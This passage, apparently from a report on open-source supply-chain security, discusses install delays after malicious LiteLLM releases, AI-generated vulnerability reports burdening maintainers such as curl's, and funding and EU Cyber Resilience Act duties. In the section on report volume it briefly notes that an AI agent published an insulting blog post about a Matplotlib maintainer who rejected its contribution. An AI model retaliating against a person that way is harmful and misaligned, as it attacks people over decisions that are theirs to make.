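A seven-day delay would have kept out the October release, because the bad version was on PyPI for only 104 minutes. Without a delay, the risk depended on how often a team fetched new versions. A team that fetched them once a week, at a random time, had about a 1 per cent chance of getting the malicious one. The chance was about 7 per cent (104 ÷ 1,440) for a team that fetched them once a day, and an hourly job would certainly have fetched it.

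The March release was available for longer, so the daily team would have had an 11 per cent chance of installing it. Over the year, the team would have had roughly a 17 per cent chance of installing at least one malicious version of LiteLLM. With the delay, the chance would have been zero.

Much of the benefit of waiting to install new releases comes from the first day. Among the eight earlier incidents with a known time to removal or first warning, a one-day delay would have blocked the malicious versions of chalk and axios, both LiteLLM releases and the first bad Ultralytics release. A seven-day delay would have blocked only one more, the fake torchtriton package, which was available for five days. Neither delay would have been long enough to stop XZ. A delay would have given only partial protection against the Trivy attack, because the attackers also redirected old version labels to new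 code, and an installer would treat code under a year-old label as mature.

These counts are based on the assumption that attacks would have been detected as quickly if more people had waited. They also exclude undiscovered attacks, against which a long delay may be most valuable.

PyPI now recommends waiting before installing new releases, using three days as its example. The installer uv already had a setting for this in March, and PyPI expected pip, the standard installer, to gain one in version 26.1 in April. PyPI advises setting the delay for the whole machine so that it applies to every installation. A machine-wide setting matters more now that AI agents install packages too. Bloom Security found that agents add about 70 packages a month to a typical machine in the large companies it studied, and close to 350 to some developers' machines.

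Users have to turn on the Python installer's delay, and many of those who installed LiteLLM in March had not even pinned its version. A lock file would also have protected them. It records the exact version and fingerprint of every package, and those versions stay the same until someone updates the file. Cornelißen recommends using both the delay and a lock file, and selecting container images by their fingerprint, because the delay does not affect images.

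### If everyone waits

Cal Paterson's complaint about free-riding becomes more serious as more users delay installing new releases. If everybody waits a week, no machine will show signs of compromise from a malicious release during that week, and it may still be undetected on the eighth day.

The October attack supports Woodruff's reply that security companies will keep looking. Lidor Machluf, who reported the release after 27 minutes, works for a security company, and delays would give such researchers more time.

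The March attack supports Paterson. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* notes that the malware accidentally crashed a user's machine, and the first report came only after that crash. If commercial scanners had already detected the malware, their vendors had not told the registry.

A rough calculation suggests that widespread waiting would still have been worthwhile in March. Users were downloading the malicious versions about 780 times a minute, and McMahon's machine fetched one six minutes after the second version appeared. If nine out of ten users had been waiting, downloads would have fallen to 78 a minute, and the malware might have taken an hour to reach somebody who would notice and investigate. The first report would then have come 54 minutes later. If PyPI had responded at the same speed, users would have downloaded the malicious versions about 16,000 times before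 the block (78 a minute for 206 minutes), compared with the actual 119,000.

The smaller number of people exposed would have outweighed the slower discovery. But McMahon's six minutes may have been lucky, and the reasoning fails if everyone waits for the same period, because a release that scanners miss would then reach all its users at once. Organisations would be safer choosing different delays, with test machines that hold no valuable keys installing new releases first. A large company could run such a machine at little cost and report whatever it finds.

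### When waiting is the dangerous choice

Delaying updates can also delay security fixes. On 15 October, six days before the malicious release, Woollacott (2026) reported in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that LiteLLM users should install a fix immediately. If the fixed version had come out that day, a team with a strict seven-day delay would have kept running the flawed version until 22 October.

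If a team had exempted LiteLLM from the delay on the 15th and forgotten to end the exemption, its next automatic update might have fetched the malicious version on the 21st. If the team had exempted only the fixed version and kept the delay for later ones, it would have been safe from both the flaw and the malicious version.

Such exceptions can determine whether waiting does more good than harm. The team that updates daily had a 17 per cent chance of installing a malicious LiteLLM release in 2026. If LiteLLM issued six urgent fixes a year and the team delayed each by a week, it would run software with a publicly known flaw for 42 days a year. Assuming equal damage in both cases, waiting would do more harm than good if the chance of an attacker using the flaw against this team was more than about 0.4 per cent a day (17 ÷ 42). A server open to the internet could easily face that level of risk,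 while a program on a closed laboratory network probably would not.

LiteLLM shares Madhavapeddy's worry about AI agents and warns that a public fix can give attackers "an immediate blueprint", so it now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first and publishes them after the registry's users have had time to update. After the October attack, the registry was already distributing a fix for vulnerabilities that LiteLLM planned to announce on 27 October. PyTorchKR describes the registry as a service for enterprise customers and notes that everyone else must watch for the public announcement. A free user who then waited another seven days would be unprotected during the week when attackers were most likely to be studying the fix.

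Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default. PyPI recommends combining delays with a scanner that warns about known flaws, and pip and uv let users lift the delay for a single installation. Specifying the exact patched version limits which new releases can be installed, although new versions of its dependencies could still be included unless the team has locked them.

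### How much work each safeguard gives a volunteer

Registry quarantine and users' update delays require no money or work from maintainers. Registry staff and security researchers handle quarantine, and each user who delays updates accepts the drawbacks of waiting. A maintainer may not know that a user has set a delay. Comparing packages with public code would also require nothing from maintainers if registries did it.

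Two-step login takes a few minutes to set up and a few seconds at each login. It can also lock out a maintainer who loses a phone, so PyPI needs people who can tell whether a request for help comes from the maintainer or a thief.

Trusted publishing can save work in the long run because maintainers no longer have to store and replace tokens. Getting started is harder for someone who has always built a small library on a home computer. They must first create a pipeline on one of the four services PyPI supports for trusted publishing (GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState), and then keep it secure. PyPI advises fixing the exact version of every tool the pipeline uses, so somebody has to update those versions from time to time. It also recommends Zizmor, a free program that finds risky settings, which should spare volunteers much of the reading. Attestations come with trusted publishing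 and need little further attention.

If the change took four hours for each of the roughly 794,000 projects on PyPI, it would require about 3.2 million hours, or some 1,800 years of full-time work, much of it on packages that almost nobody uses. Limiting the effort to the 5,000 most important packages would reduce it to about 11 years of work, which a modest fund could pay for.

Scorecard ratings and reproducible builds take more work, and the work recurs. A maintainer can raise a rating quickly by adding a policy file, but having every change reviewed requires a colleague. A build may stop being reproducible whenever one of its tools changes, and someone then has to find out why. Few volunteers will enjoy that work if their library's users have never asked for reproducible builds.

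Required approval is the hardest check for a project with one maintainer. PyPI suggests requiring a review before each release, but a sole maintainer can comply by approving the release from the same account that prepared it. That may stop a faulty pipeline from publishing by itself, but it gives no protection if an attacker has taken over the account, because the attacker can both prepare and approve a release.

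## Whether AI bug-finding relieves maintainers or overloads them

Maintainers also have to deal with flaws that other people report, and AI has made reports much easier to produce. In 2026 AI models found thousands of real flaws in open-source code. But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody has checked the report, written a fix and released it, and users have installed it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up those later steps.

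### From a finding to a repaired machine

Checking vulnerability reports is often the slowest step in handling them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in billions of devices. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says that each report takes hours or days to assess, while the fix is usually quick. He also quotes an estimate from the security company Contrast Security for an AI scan of a business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time.

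In Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, Ulises Gascon, a security engineer for Node.js, writes that when maintainers handle their first security report, the code change is usually small, but they get stuck on the unfamiliar procedure around it. In most projects, only one person receives the report. GitHub provides a private workspace for preparing a fix, but a project's automated tests don't run there, so the maintainer has to test by hand.

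After maintainers release a new version, users still have to install it. A large US power company found an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows machines and asked the project to update it. As Stenberg (2026) explains in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, curl's developers couldn't, because another company's application had installed that copy and only that company could safely replace it.

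### 88,601 vulnerabilities by the end of October

CVE records are the standard public entries for known vulnerabilities. Gascon cites a count of 88,601 for 2026 up to 29 October, 125 per cent more than by the same date in 2025. The OpenJS Foundation, which issues these records for a group of JavaScript projects, went from issuing three in 2025 to almost 150.

AI is probably a large part of the reason, but more organisations may also be filing records for trivial problems. The research group Epoch AI limited its analysis to 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Mozilla and Linux, to avoid unreliable submissions. It still saw a spike, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly caused some of it.

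CVE counts leave out rejected reports, which also take maintainers' time. The maintainers of Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, close about 95 per cent of the reports they receive, and many of the closed reports include a working demonstration. A demonstration shows that the code does what the report describes, which may not be a flaw. A library for reading files, for example, will read a password file if the program using it passes it that file's name.

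Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told the news site Axios that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. Each report can take a maintainer two to eight unplanned hours. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, many submitters can't answer questions about their reports. One AI agent reportedly published an insulting blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, who had turned down its contribution. The agent apologised the next day.

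### curl's reports became better and more frequent

Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. Some described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. The project ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. In March it went back to accepting reports through HackerOne, a company that manages such reports, but no longer paid for them.

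By April the invented reports had almost disappeared, but the total number of reports was still growing. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 per cent of them described real vulnerabilities. In May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at more than one a day.

The table shows roughly what this meant for the maintainers' time. It assumes four hours to check each report, which is within Robinson's range.

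| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15.5% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities per week | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Hours of checking per week | 14 | 28 |
| Hours per confirmed vulnerability | 80 | 26 |

On these figures, maintainers confirmed three times as many vulnerabilities per hour of checking as before, but they had to spend twice as many hours on it. Stenberg also says that better reports take longer to assess, so the gain may be smaller. If each report took 12 hours, maintainers would spend about as much time per confirmed vulnerability as they did in 2025.

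The work began to affect the maintainers' lives. Stenberg's wife raised concerns about his hours, and in July the whole team took a month off from handling vulnerability reports. Within days they felt relieved and were again working on features they had neglected. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but he says no company signed up as a result.

In October, curl brought a release forward to fix a serious flaw, the first it had rated high since 2023, along with 21 lesser ones. If someone had found the serious flaw at the start of July, the report might have waited a month. Since 26 October, the project has handled reports of minor flaws in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg concedes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

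It is less clear that reports have improved everywhere. Developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. The projects included Python itself and Prometheus, the monitoring system in Cesarano and Monperrus's AI stack. But *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey that found that poor AI submissions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. The same month, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) described a freeze in Google's bounty for open-source bugs amid a flood of badly researched AI reports.

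Bounties may explain some of the difference, since they encourage people to submit anything that might qualify. curl stopped paying them around the time models were getting better at finding flaws, so its experience can't show which change mattered more.

### Three AI-assisted reviews of curl

AI companies have also examined curl directly or worked with people who did. In May, a report based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers accepted one of them (Stenberg, 2026). In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining the code in cooperation with OpenAI. In November, curl received its first results from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up.

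| Review | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 | – | – |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The June figure comes from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026, about a week after the review, so it may have risen later.

For one of the 45 scanner findings, the recommended fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. But 41 of the 45, or 91 per cent, identified something that needed fixing. The scanner was good at finding mistakes but poor at judging which ones put users at risk. curl has also raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability. It is one of the most closely examined projects in the world, so its remaining mistakes may be unusually minor, and a scan of a neglected library could find more serious ones.

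A neglected library would also have fewer people to deal with the results. Checking 45 findings at four hours each would take 180 hours, or 20 hours per person for curl's core team of about nine. A sole maintainer with five hours a week to spare would need 36 weeks.

### Anthropic's 5,087 reports and 629 patches

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures of any AI company on what happens to its findings. It began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations search important software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. It has also used its models to scan open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the open-source work up to 2 November:

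| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of everything reported. As of May, they had patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most maintainers were still within the usual 90-day period before publication. The numbers of patches and reports both rose after that.

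*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 421 patches as of its late-August update. By 2 November the total was 629, an increase of about 90 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need about four years to patch the other 4,458 findings, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. It will probably take less time, since some of those reports will be false alarms or flaws that maintainers reasonably decide not to fix. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

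In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about so many findings with so few patches, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, found only 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although the headline figure was 421. Stenberg's experience suggests that there may be few patches because maintainers are busy, but that doesn't explain why the two counts differ.

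Anthropic itself blames a shortage of people. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also had confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported, because writing careful reports takes time. These unreported flaws are no safer than undiscovered ones, and an attacker with a similar model might find them too.

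### Relief for projects with staff

Mozilla, which employs people to work on its open-source Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas volunteers usually have to fix open-source flaws and coordinate the disclosure. The comparison is rough because the two groups of flaws may differ in difficulty.

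The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, used Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its repositories in three days in August. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how its security staff prepared the scans and are passing the results to the projects, which have begun making fixes. A volunteer who maintains a project alone has no security staff to sort the results first.

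Some programmes supply patches as well as reports. Google's CodeMender contributes finished fixes, like the 72 that Zorz cites. Many of the OSS Scanner's findings came with a suggested patch. A few were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often curl's maintainers had to analyse the problem and write the fix themselves.

### Few published results for AI libraries

Anthropic's published findings include flaws in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and runc, a program that starts containers. AI companies rely on all three, as do most other companies with servers. None of the published findings is in a library made for training or serving models. Anthropic withholds a project's name until its disclosure period ends, so the 680 projects that have received reports may include some AI libraries.

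In an audit, a human expert found the Starlette flaw that affected vLLM. Starlette's maintainer was already working through many other security reports. AI searches would add to that workload, but they could still do a lot of good in this part of the stack, where flaws in language models' dependencies had typically gone undisclosed for more than four years.

### The October race over PHP

The two critical flaws in PHP, the web language, are a useful case because AI helped expose the danger and the final rush to fix them took place in public. PHP is not, however, part of the usual software for training or serving AI models.

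Human auditors had already come close to one of the flaws in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in several years (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Every fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many extensions. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had plenty of other work. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, called this "a structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Quintin was roughly right that PHP depends on a small number of people, even though it has a foundation.

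AI-assisted research settled the doubt about how serious the flaw was. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that a team called Calif used AI to help work out how an attacker could use the flaws. The findings alarmed PHP's developers in August, and they then took about two months to finish a fix that had been stuck for two years.

PHP planned to release patches for two critical flaws on Thursday 22 October. On the 20th, details leaked on social media, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois (2026) writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that PHP responded by bringing the release forward a day. Some attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon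 had recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out.

*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the patches. According to InfoQ, website operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline.

The internet company Cloudflare saw early attacks on the morning of 21 October, according to a report that Daubois cites, but on 30 October Whittaker judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of hacked websites. Five days later, the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that "ravages servers". A headline is weak evidence of how many servers attackers had reached, but Whittaker wrote too early to rule out attacks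 in November.

Defenders seem to have won at least the first nine days, partly because the flaws were famous and organisations were willing to shut down their own websites. A flaw in an obscure Python library would get far less attention, and a company might not know it had the library.

### Which part of the work a patch saves

Wolf and Cochran argue that maintainers need fixes more than they need further reports, but Stenberg and Gascon both say that for routine flaws, writing the fix is the easier part. Suppose a maintainer spends six hours deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability and one hour fixing it. A ready-made patch that takes half an hour to review would save half an hour out of seven. A report already checked by someone competent might save several hours.

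Patches may help more with difficult flaws, which take longer to fix. But the PHP team's problem in 2024 was choosing between fixes that would each harm some users. A model could have drafted all the fixes quickly, and the team would still have had to choose between them.

Paid checking therefore looks like the better use of money for most projects. Outside firms can weed out false reports, but they know less than maintainers about how people use the software. The firms that Anthropic hired gave findings the same severity rating as Claude 88 per cent of the time. But among published findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that way. It would help if each project wrote down which dangers it tries to protect users from, as Gascon recommends, so that reporters and their AI tools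 could discard irrelevant findings before sending them.

AI companies could pay for more of this work, and the $12.5 million they contributed in March is a start. In ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports*, Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman warns that grants alone won't solve the problem, but says OpenSSF has people who can help maintainers sort reports. GitHub writes in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* that it is changing its private reporting system to reduce the burden of poor reports.

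The overload could also ease by itself if AI tools run out of old flaws to find. Earlier automated testing tools found many bugs at first and then fewer, and Stenberg mentions a suggestion that AI might plateau similarly within a few years. Developers keep adding new flaws, though, and the tools keep improving. In April Stenberg expected curl to publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November it had confirmed 81.

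## Who should pay for upkeep and answer for failures

No company signed up for paid support when curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports. Many firms could have used the help, but they could also expect the team to return in August whether they paid or not.

### Why each user waits for another to pay

Suppose a library costs $100,000 a year to maintain and 1,000 companies use it. Good upkeep saves each of them $1,000 a year by preventing emergencies. The upkeep is worth $1 million, ten times its cost, but no company would pay for it alone, because that would mean spending $100,000 to save $1,000. If they all shared the bill, each would pay $100 and come out $900 ahead. A company that kept its $100 would come out $1,000 ahead, as long as the others paid. So each company does best by letting the others pay, and if enough of them do that, nobody maintains the library.

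One very large user can change the result. A company that saved $150,000 a year would pay the whole bill out of self-interest, and the other 999 would benefit for free. PyTorch is roughly in this position, since several large companies need it enough to pay people to work on it. A progress-bar library rarely matters that much to any one firm, even if its total value is enormous. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning would help explain why big frameworks tend to have teams while small utilities often have one person.

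Even a company willing to fund its dependencies would have to find out who maintains each package and how to send them money. Cesarano and Monperrus's 48 projects depend on 11,508 packages, and paying $100 a year for each would cost about $1.15 million.

### What companies give voluntarily

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, much of which is meant to help maintainers handle the large number of AI-generated reports they receive. AWS said its new contribution was $2.5 million. The announcement contains no breakdown of the rest and no commitment to repeat the grants.

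Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. Those three companies account for five of the seven donors. Their combined plans come to about $1.1 million a minute, so the entire grant equals roughly 11 minutes of their capital spending.

Almost any donation looks small compared with the cost of a data centre, and the comparison leaves out the companies' main contribution, which is staff. Andres Freund was working for Microsoft when he found the XZ backdoor. If engineers cost $300,000 a year each, a hundred would cost $30 million, more than twice the March grants, and these companies almost certainly employ far more than a hundred people on open-source code. But these large users mostly assign employees to the projects they need most, which does little for the libraries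 that matter slightly to everyone. OpenAI's sponsorship of tqdm, whatever its size, is a welcome exception.

Sentry, which makes software for tracking errors, is much smaller than any of these companies. According to Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026), it now gives $1 million a year, up from $750,000. That is 8 per cent of what the seven AI donors announced together. Nearly half goes through thanks.dev, which solves the clerical problem by identifying the packages a company depends on and dividing the money among their maintainers. Sentry also works with researchers to find and pay the maintainers of "phantom dependencies", components that the usual tools may miss, such as the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV that exposed vLLM servers to attack. The FFmpeg project receives $5,000 from Sentry.

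Sentry also started the Open Source Pledge in 2024 to get other businesses to pay, with an initial minimum of $2,000 a year per developer employed. At that rate, a company with 30,000 developers would pay at least $60 million a year, nearly five times the March grants. Nobody can enforce the pledge, so it relies on reputation. That probably works best on firms like Sentry, whose customers are developers and may notice who pays.

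### What sponsors may get in return

A sponsor who provides most of a maintainer's income has influence without asking for it, because the maintainer knows the money could stop. Sentry largely avoids this by dividing its thanks.dev money among many maintainers. If 500 maintainers shared it, each would get about $990 a year, which is too little to give Sentry any influence over them but also too little to hire anyone. A salary for a second person would help a thinly maintained library most, but it would also give the sponsor the most influence.

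The donors behind the March grants are more likely to exert influence through what the money buys. Their models help produce the reports that overload maintainers, and they favour more AI as part of the solution. Stormy Peters of AWS says in the Linux Foundation announcement that "the same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them". She may be right, but some maintainers might have preferred another person to work with over an AI tool. Alpha-Omega acts as an intermediary between the donors and the projects, which should help limit the donors' influence, although the same companies back Alpha-Omega. None of this is evidence that a donor has steered a project's decisions.

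### Public money and the proposed European fund

When everyone uses a good but nobody buys it, governments usually tax everyone to pay for it. In the example above, a tax would collect $100 from each of the 1,000 companies, including those that would rather wait for others to pay. A public fund can also pay for libraries that no single firm cares about. But countries also have an incentive to wait for each other. When German taxpayers pay to fix curl, French companies benefit just as much, so France has less reason to start its own fund.

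OpenForum Europe's *Investing in Open Source Sustainability and Security* proposed an EU-wide fund, modelled on Germany's, to maintain existing software at a time when politicians prefer to build something new. OpenForum Europe disclosed that GitHub was among the funders of the feasibility study that followed. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, would presumably like taxpayers to share the cost of upkeep. Stenberg's *EU-STF for funding critical Open Source* (2025) supported the idea and disclosed that curl had received German money and might benefit again. In May 2026, project leaders, companies and researchers made the case for the fund to the European Commission in OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026).

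The European Commission's *Open Source Strategy*, released in June, includes an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had asked for a maintenance fund and considers that request met in all but name. OSI also reports that the Commission will list the most critical dependencies to guide its spending.

The size of the instrument is less clear. The strategy aims to mobilise €2 billion over seven years, or about €286 million a year, but FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) points out that this money has to cover every measure in the strategy. *Europe turns to Open Source for independence* compares the plan with the €264 billion that Europe spends each year, mostly on proprietary American products, and notes that the strategy is not a law.

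If a tenth of the money went to maintenance, which is only a guess, it would pay for about 290 people at €100,000 each. npow found 1,228 deeply buried npm packages that only one account could publish, so 290 people could help considerably if each maintained several. Public sponsors also have their own aims. The strategy is meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, so officials might favour European projects over equally important ones run from elsewhere.

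### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Paying for upkeep through donations and taxes leaves open who must act when a package fails. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) assigns that duty mainly to manufacturers, the companies that supply software or connected devices commercially in the EU. Under the act, a manufacturer is responsible for the free code it chose to include, much as Depierre argued.

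A manufacturer must exercise "due diligence" on every outside component, even one from a volunteer who has no duties. That might mean checking that the component gets regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases or testing it. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer, repair its own product and share any fix it has written. It must keep handling vulnerabilities for the product's expected life, normally at least five years.

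Open-source projects get lighter treatment, and the act creates a new role for organisations that support them:

| Role | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Secure design, checks on components, repairs, free security updates, reporting | Yes, but small firms escape a fine for a late first warning |
| Steward, an organisation such as a foundation that sustains open-source software meant for commercial use | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, limited reporting | None |
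| Non-commercial developer | None | None |

The details on fines come from *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), a review of the law from an open-source perspective. A registry such as PyPI doesn't become a distributor with its own duties just by hosting packages.

Volunteers who accept money don't normally lose the exemption. Under the act, financial support from manufacturers is not enough to make a project commercial. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's guidance treats donation links the same way, even if the donations exceed the project's costs. A company therefore can't justify refusing to sponsor a library by saying that its money would burden the maintainer with legal duties.

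AI services fit the act awkwardly. Orrick notes that software which users reach remotely is usually out of scope. A chatbot that people open in a browser would generally escape, while a desktop assistant that they download would not. The assistant also brings in the maker's own servers if it can't work without them. Two companies could run the same version of vLLM for the same purpose and have different duties under the act. (Larger cloud providers do have duties under a separate EU law on network security.)

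The required list of components is also short, since a manufacturer must record "at the very least the top-level dependencies" of its product. The manufacturer of a product built directly on vLLM could meet that minimum by listing vLLM but not Starlette, which is two levels below vLLM in the dependency tree. The manufacturer would still have to deal with a flaw in Starlette, but might not know its product was affected.

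### Reporting since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability in their product that attackers are already using. Severe incidents include anything that has put, or could put, malicious code into the product, so a malicious release of a dependency could easily qualify. Manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident.

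A 24-hour reporting deadline is too long to stop a malicious release from spreading. PyPI blocked LiteLLM's October release after 104 minutes. Reports could still help authorities find victims, because some stolen credentials may work for months, as they did after the Trivy attack. Fermigier adds that a manufacturer need not report an exploited flaw in a dependency if its product can never reach the faulty code. Determining that within a day requires a better list of components than the legal minimum.

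It is too early to know whether the reporting helps. When the official platform opened, companies had to enter each report by hand into about twenty fields and couldn't attach files. The EU's cybersecurity agency has until September 2028 to publish its first report on trends, and the Commission has until December 2030 to evaluate the act.

Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, and the preparations are behind schedule. As of mid-September 2026, according to Fermigier, the EU had published none of the technical standards that will help companies show they comply. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* reports that the deadline for the two core standards had slipped to the end of October. The EU's legal database marks the act as changed, but the consolidated text still has its original date of November 2024, which suggests a correction rather than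 new rules.

### Whether the duties push unpaid work onto volunteers

Companies that must check their components will be tempted to ask the maintainers to do it. The Eclipse Foundation (2025) expected that maintainers with no legal duties would face more requests for documents and evidence of safe practices. A company has already asked Stenberg for a risk assessment of curl, and Socket thinks the act probably prompted the request. He suggested that the company buy a support contract.

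*Helpful replies for FOSS developers*, a sheet from the large open-source conference FOSDEM, gives volunteers ready-made refusals. If a company orders a developer to fix a bug immediately, the developer can reply that non-commercial developers have no obligations and that the company must share any fix it writes.

A volunteer maintainer can refuse a manufacturer's questionnaire quickly if they feel free to do so. Suppose 200 manufacturers include the same library and each sends a questionnaire. Answering them at two hours each would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, while pasting in a standard refusal would take about three hours. The danger is mostly to conscientious volunteers who don't know they can refuse.

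The duty to report flaws to maintainers is harder to pass to someone else. Twenty companies that scan the same library with similar AI tools may find the same mistake, and the law requires each of them to report it. A company must share a fix only if it has written one. In *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act*, Huehn says it is unclear whether the company must contribute that fix to the project in a usable form, though he leans towards thinking it must. If he is wrong, a maintainer could receive a fix that still takes hours to adapt.

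The act also allows for voluntary security attestations, in which someone assesses an open-source project once and every manufacturer can rely on the result. One assessment might replace most of those 200 questionnaires. Manufacturers or governments could pay for it, and OSI hopes that stewards will earn money this way. The Commission has promised to speed up the scheme, but it did not yet exist in September 2026.

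### A one-person library inside an AI product

Suppose an AI company sells a desktop assistant that includes a text-splitting library maintained by one unpaid person. Someone reports a serious flaw in the library while the maintainer is in hospital.

Once the main duties apply, the company will have to repair its own product and send the maintainer any fix it writes. The assistant's customers will get the repair, but other users of the library will have to wait because the only person who can publish a new version is ill. The act makes the company responsible for its product, but it doesn't give the library a second maintainer. A sponsor or a public fund would have to pay for one before the emergency.

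The duty could make companies more willing to pay. If 20 manufacturers each spend $10,000 repairing their own copies, the flaw costs them $200,000 in total. If each contributed $5,000 instead, they could hire someone to help maintain the library for a year. Each company would still prefer that the others pay, but waiting is riskier when it must repair its own product either way. A company whose chatbot runs only in a browser would face less of that pressure.

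If the flaw injured a customer, that person's claim would be against the AI company. The act works alongside a new EU directive on defective products, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable even if it wasn't careless, including for a missing security update. The directive compensates only individuals, so a business that lost its cloud keys would have to rely on its contract with the AI company or on other law. It doesn't apply to a volunteer who supplied the library non-commercially.

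### A free package from a venture-backed company

A start-up might publish a free package for connecting programs to AI models and sell an enhanced edition to large companies. BerriAI seems to be in a similar position, with its free LiteLLM package and its enterprise customers.

Donations make little sense here, because users who want to support the start-up can buy the paid edition, although the firm may spend that money on features and faster releases before security. A public fund would have trouble justifying a general grant to a firm with investors, but it could reasonably pay for an audit of the free package, since every user would get the fixes.

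The legal position is uncertain. According to Orrick, the guidance treats a firm that offers paid and free editions of its software as the manufacturer of the paid edition and only the steward of the free one, even when the code is almost identical. The firm would face no fines over the free edition, though it might have far more users.

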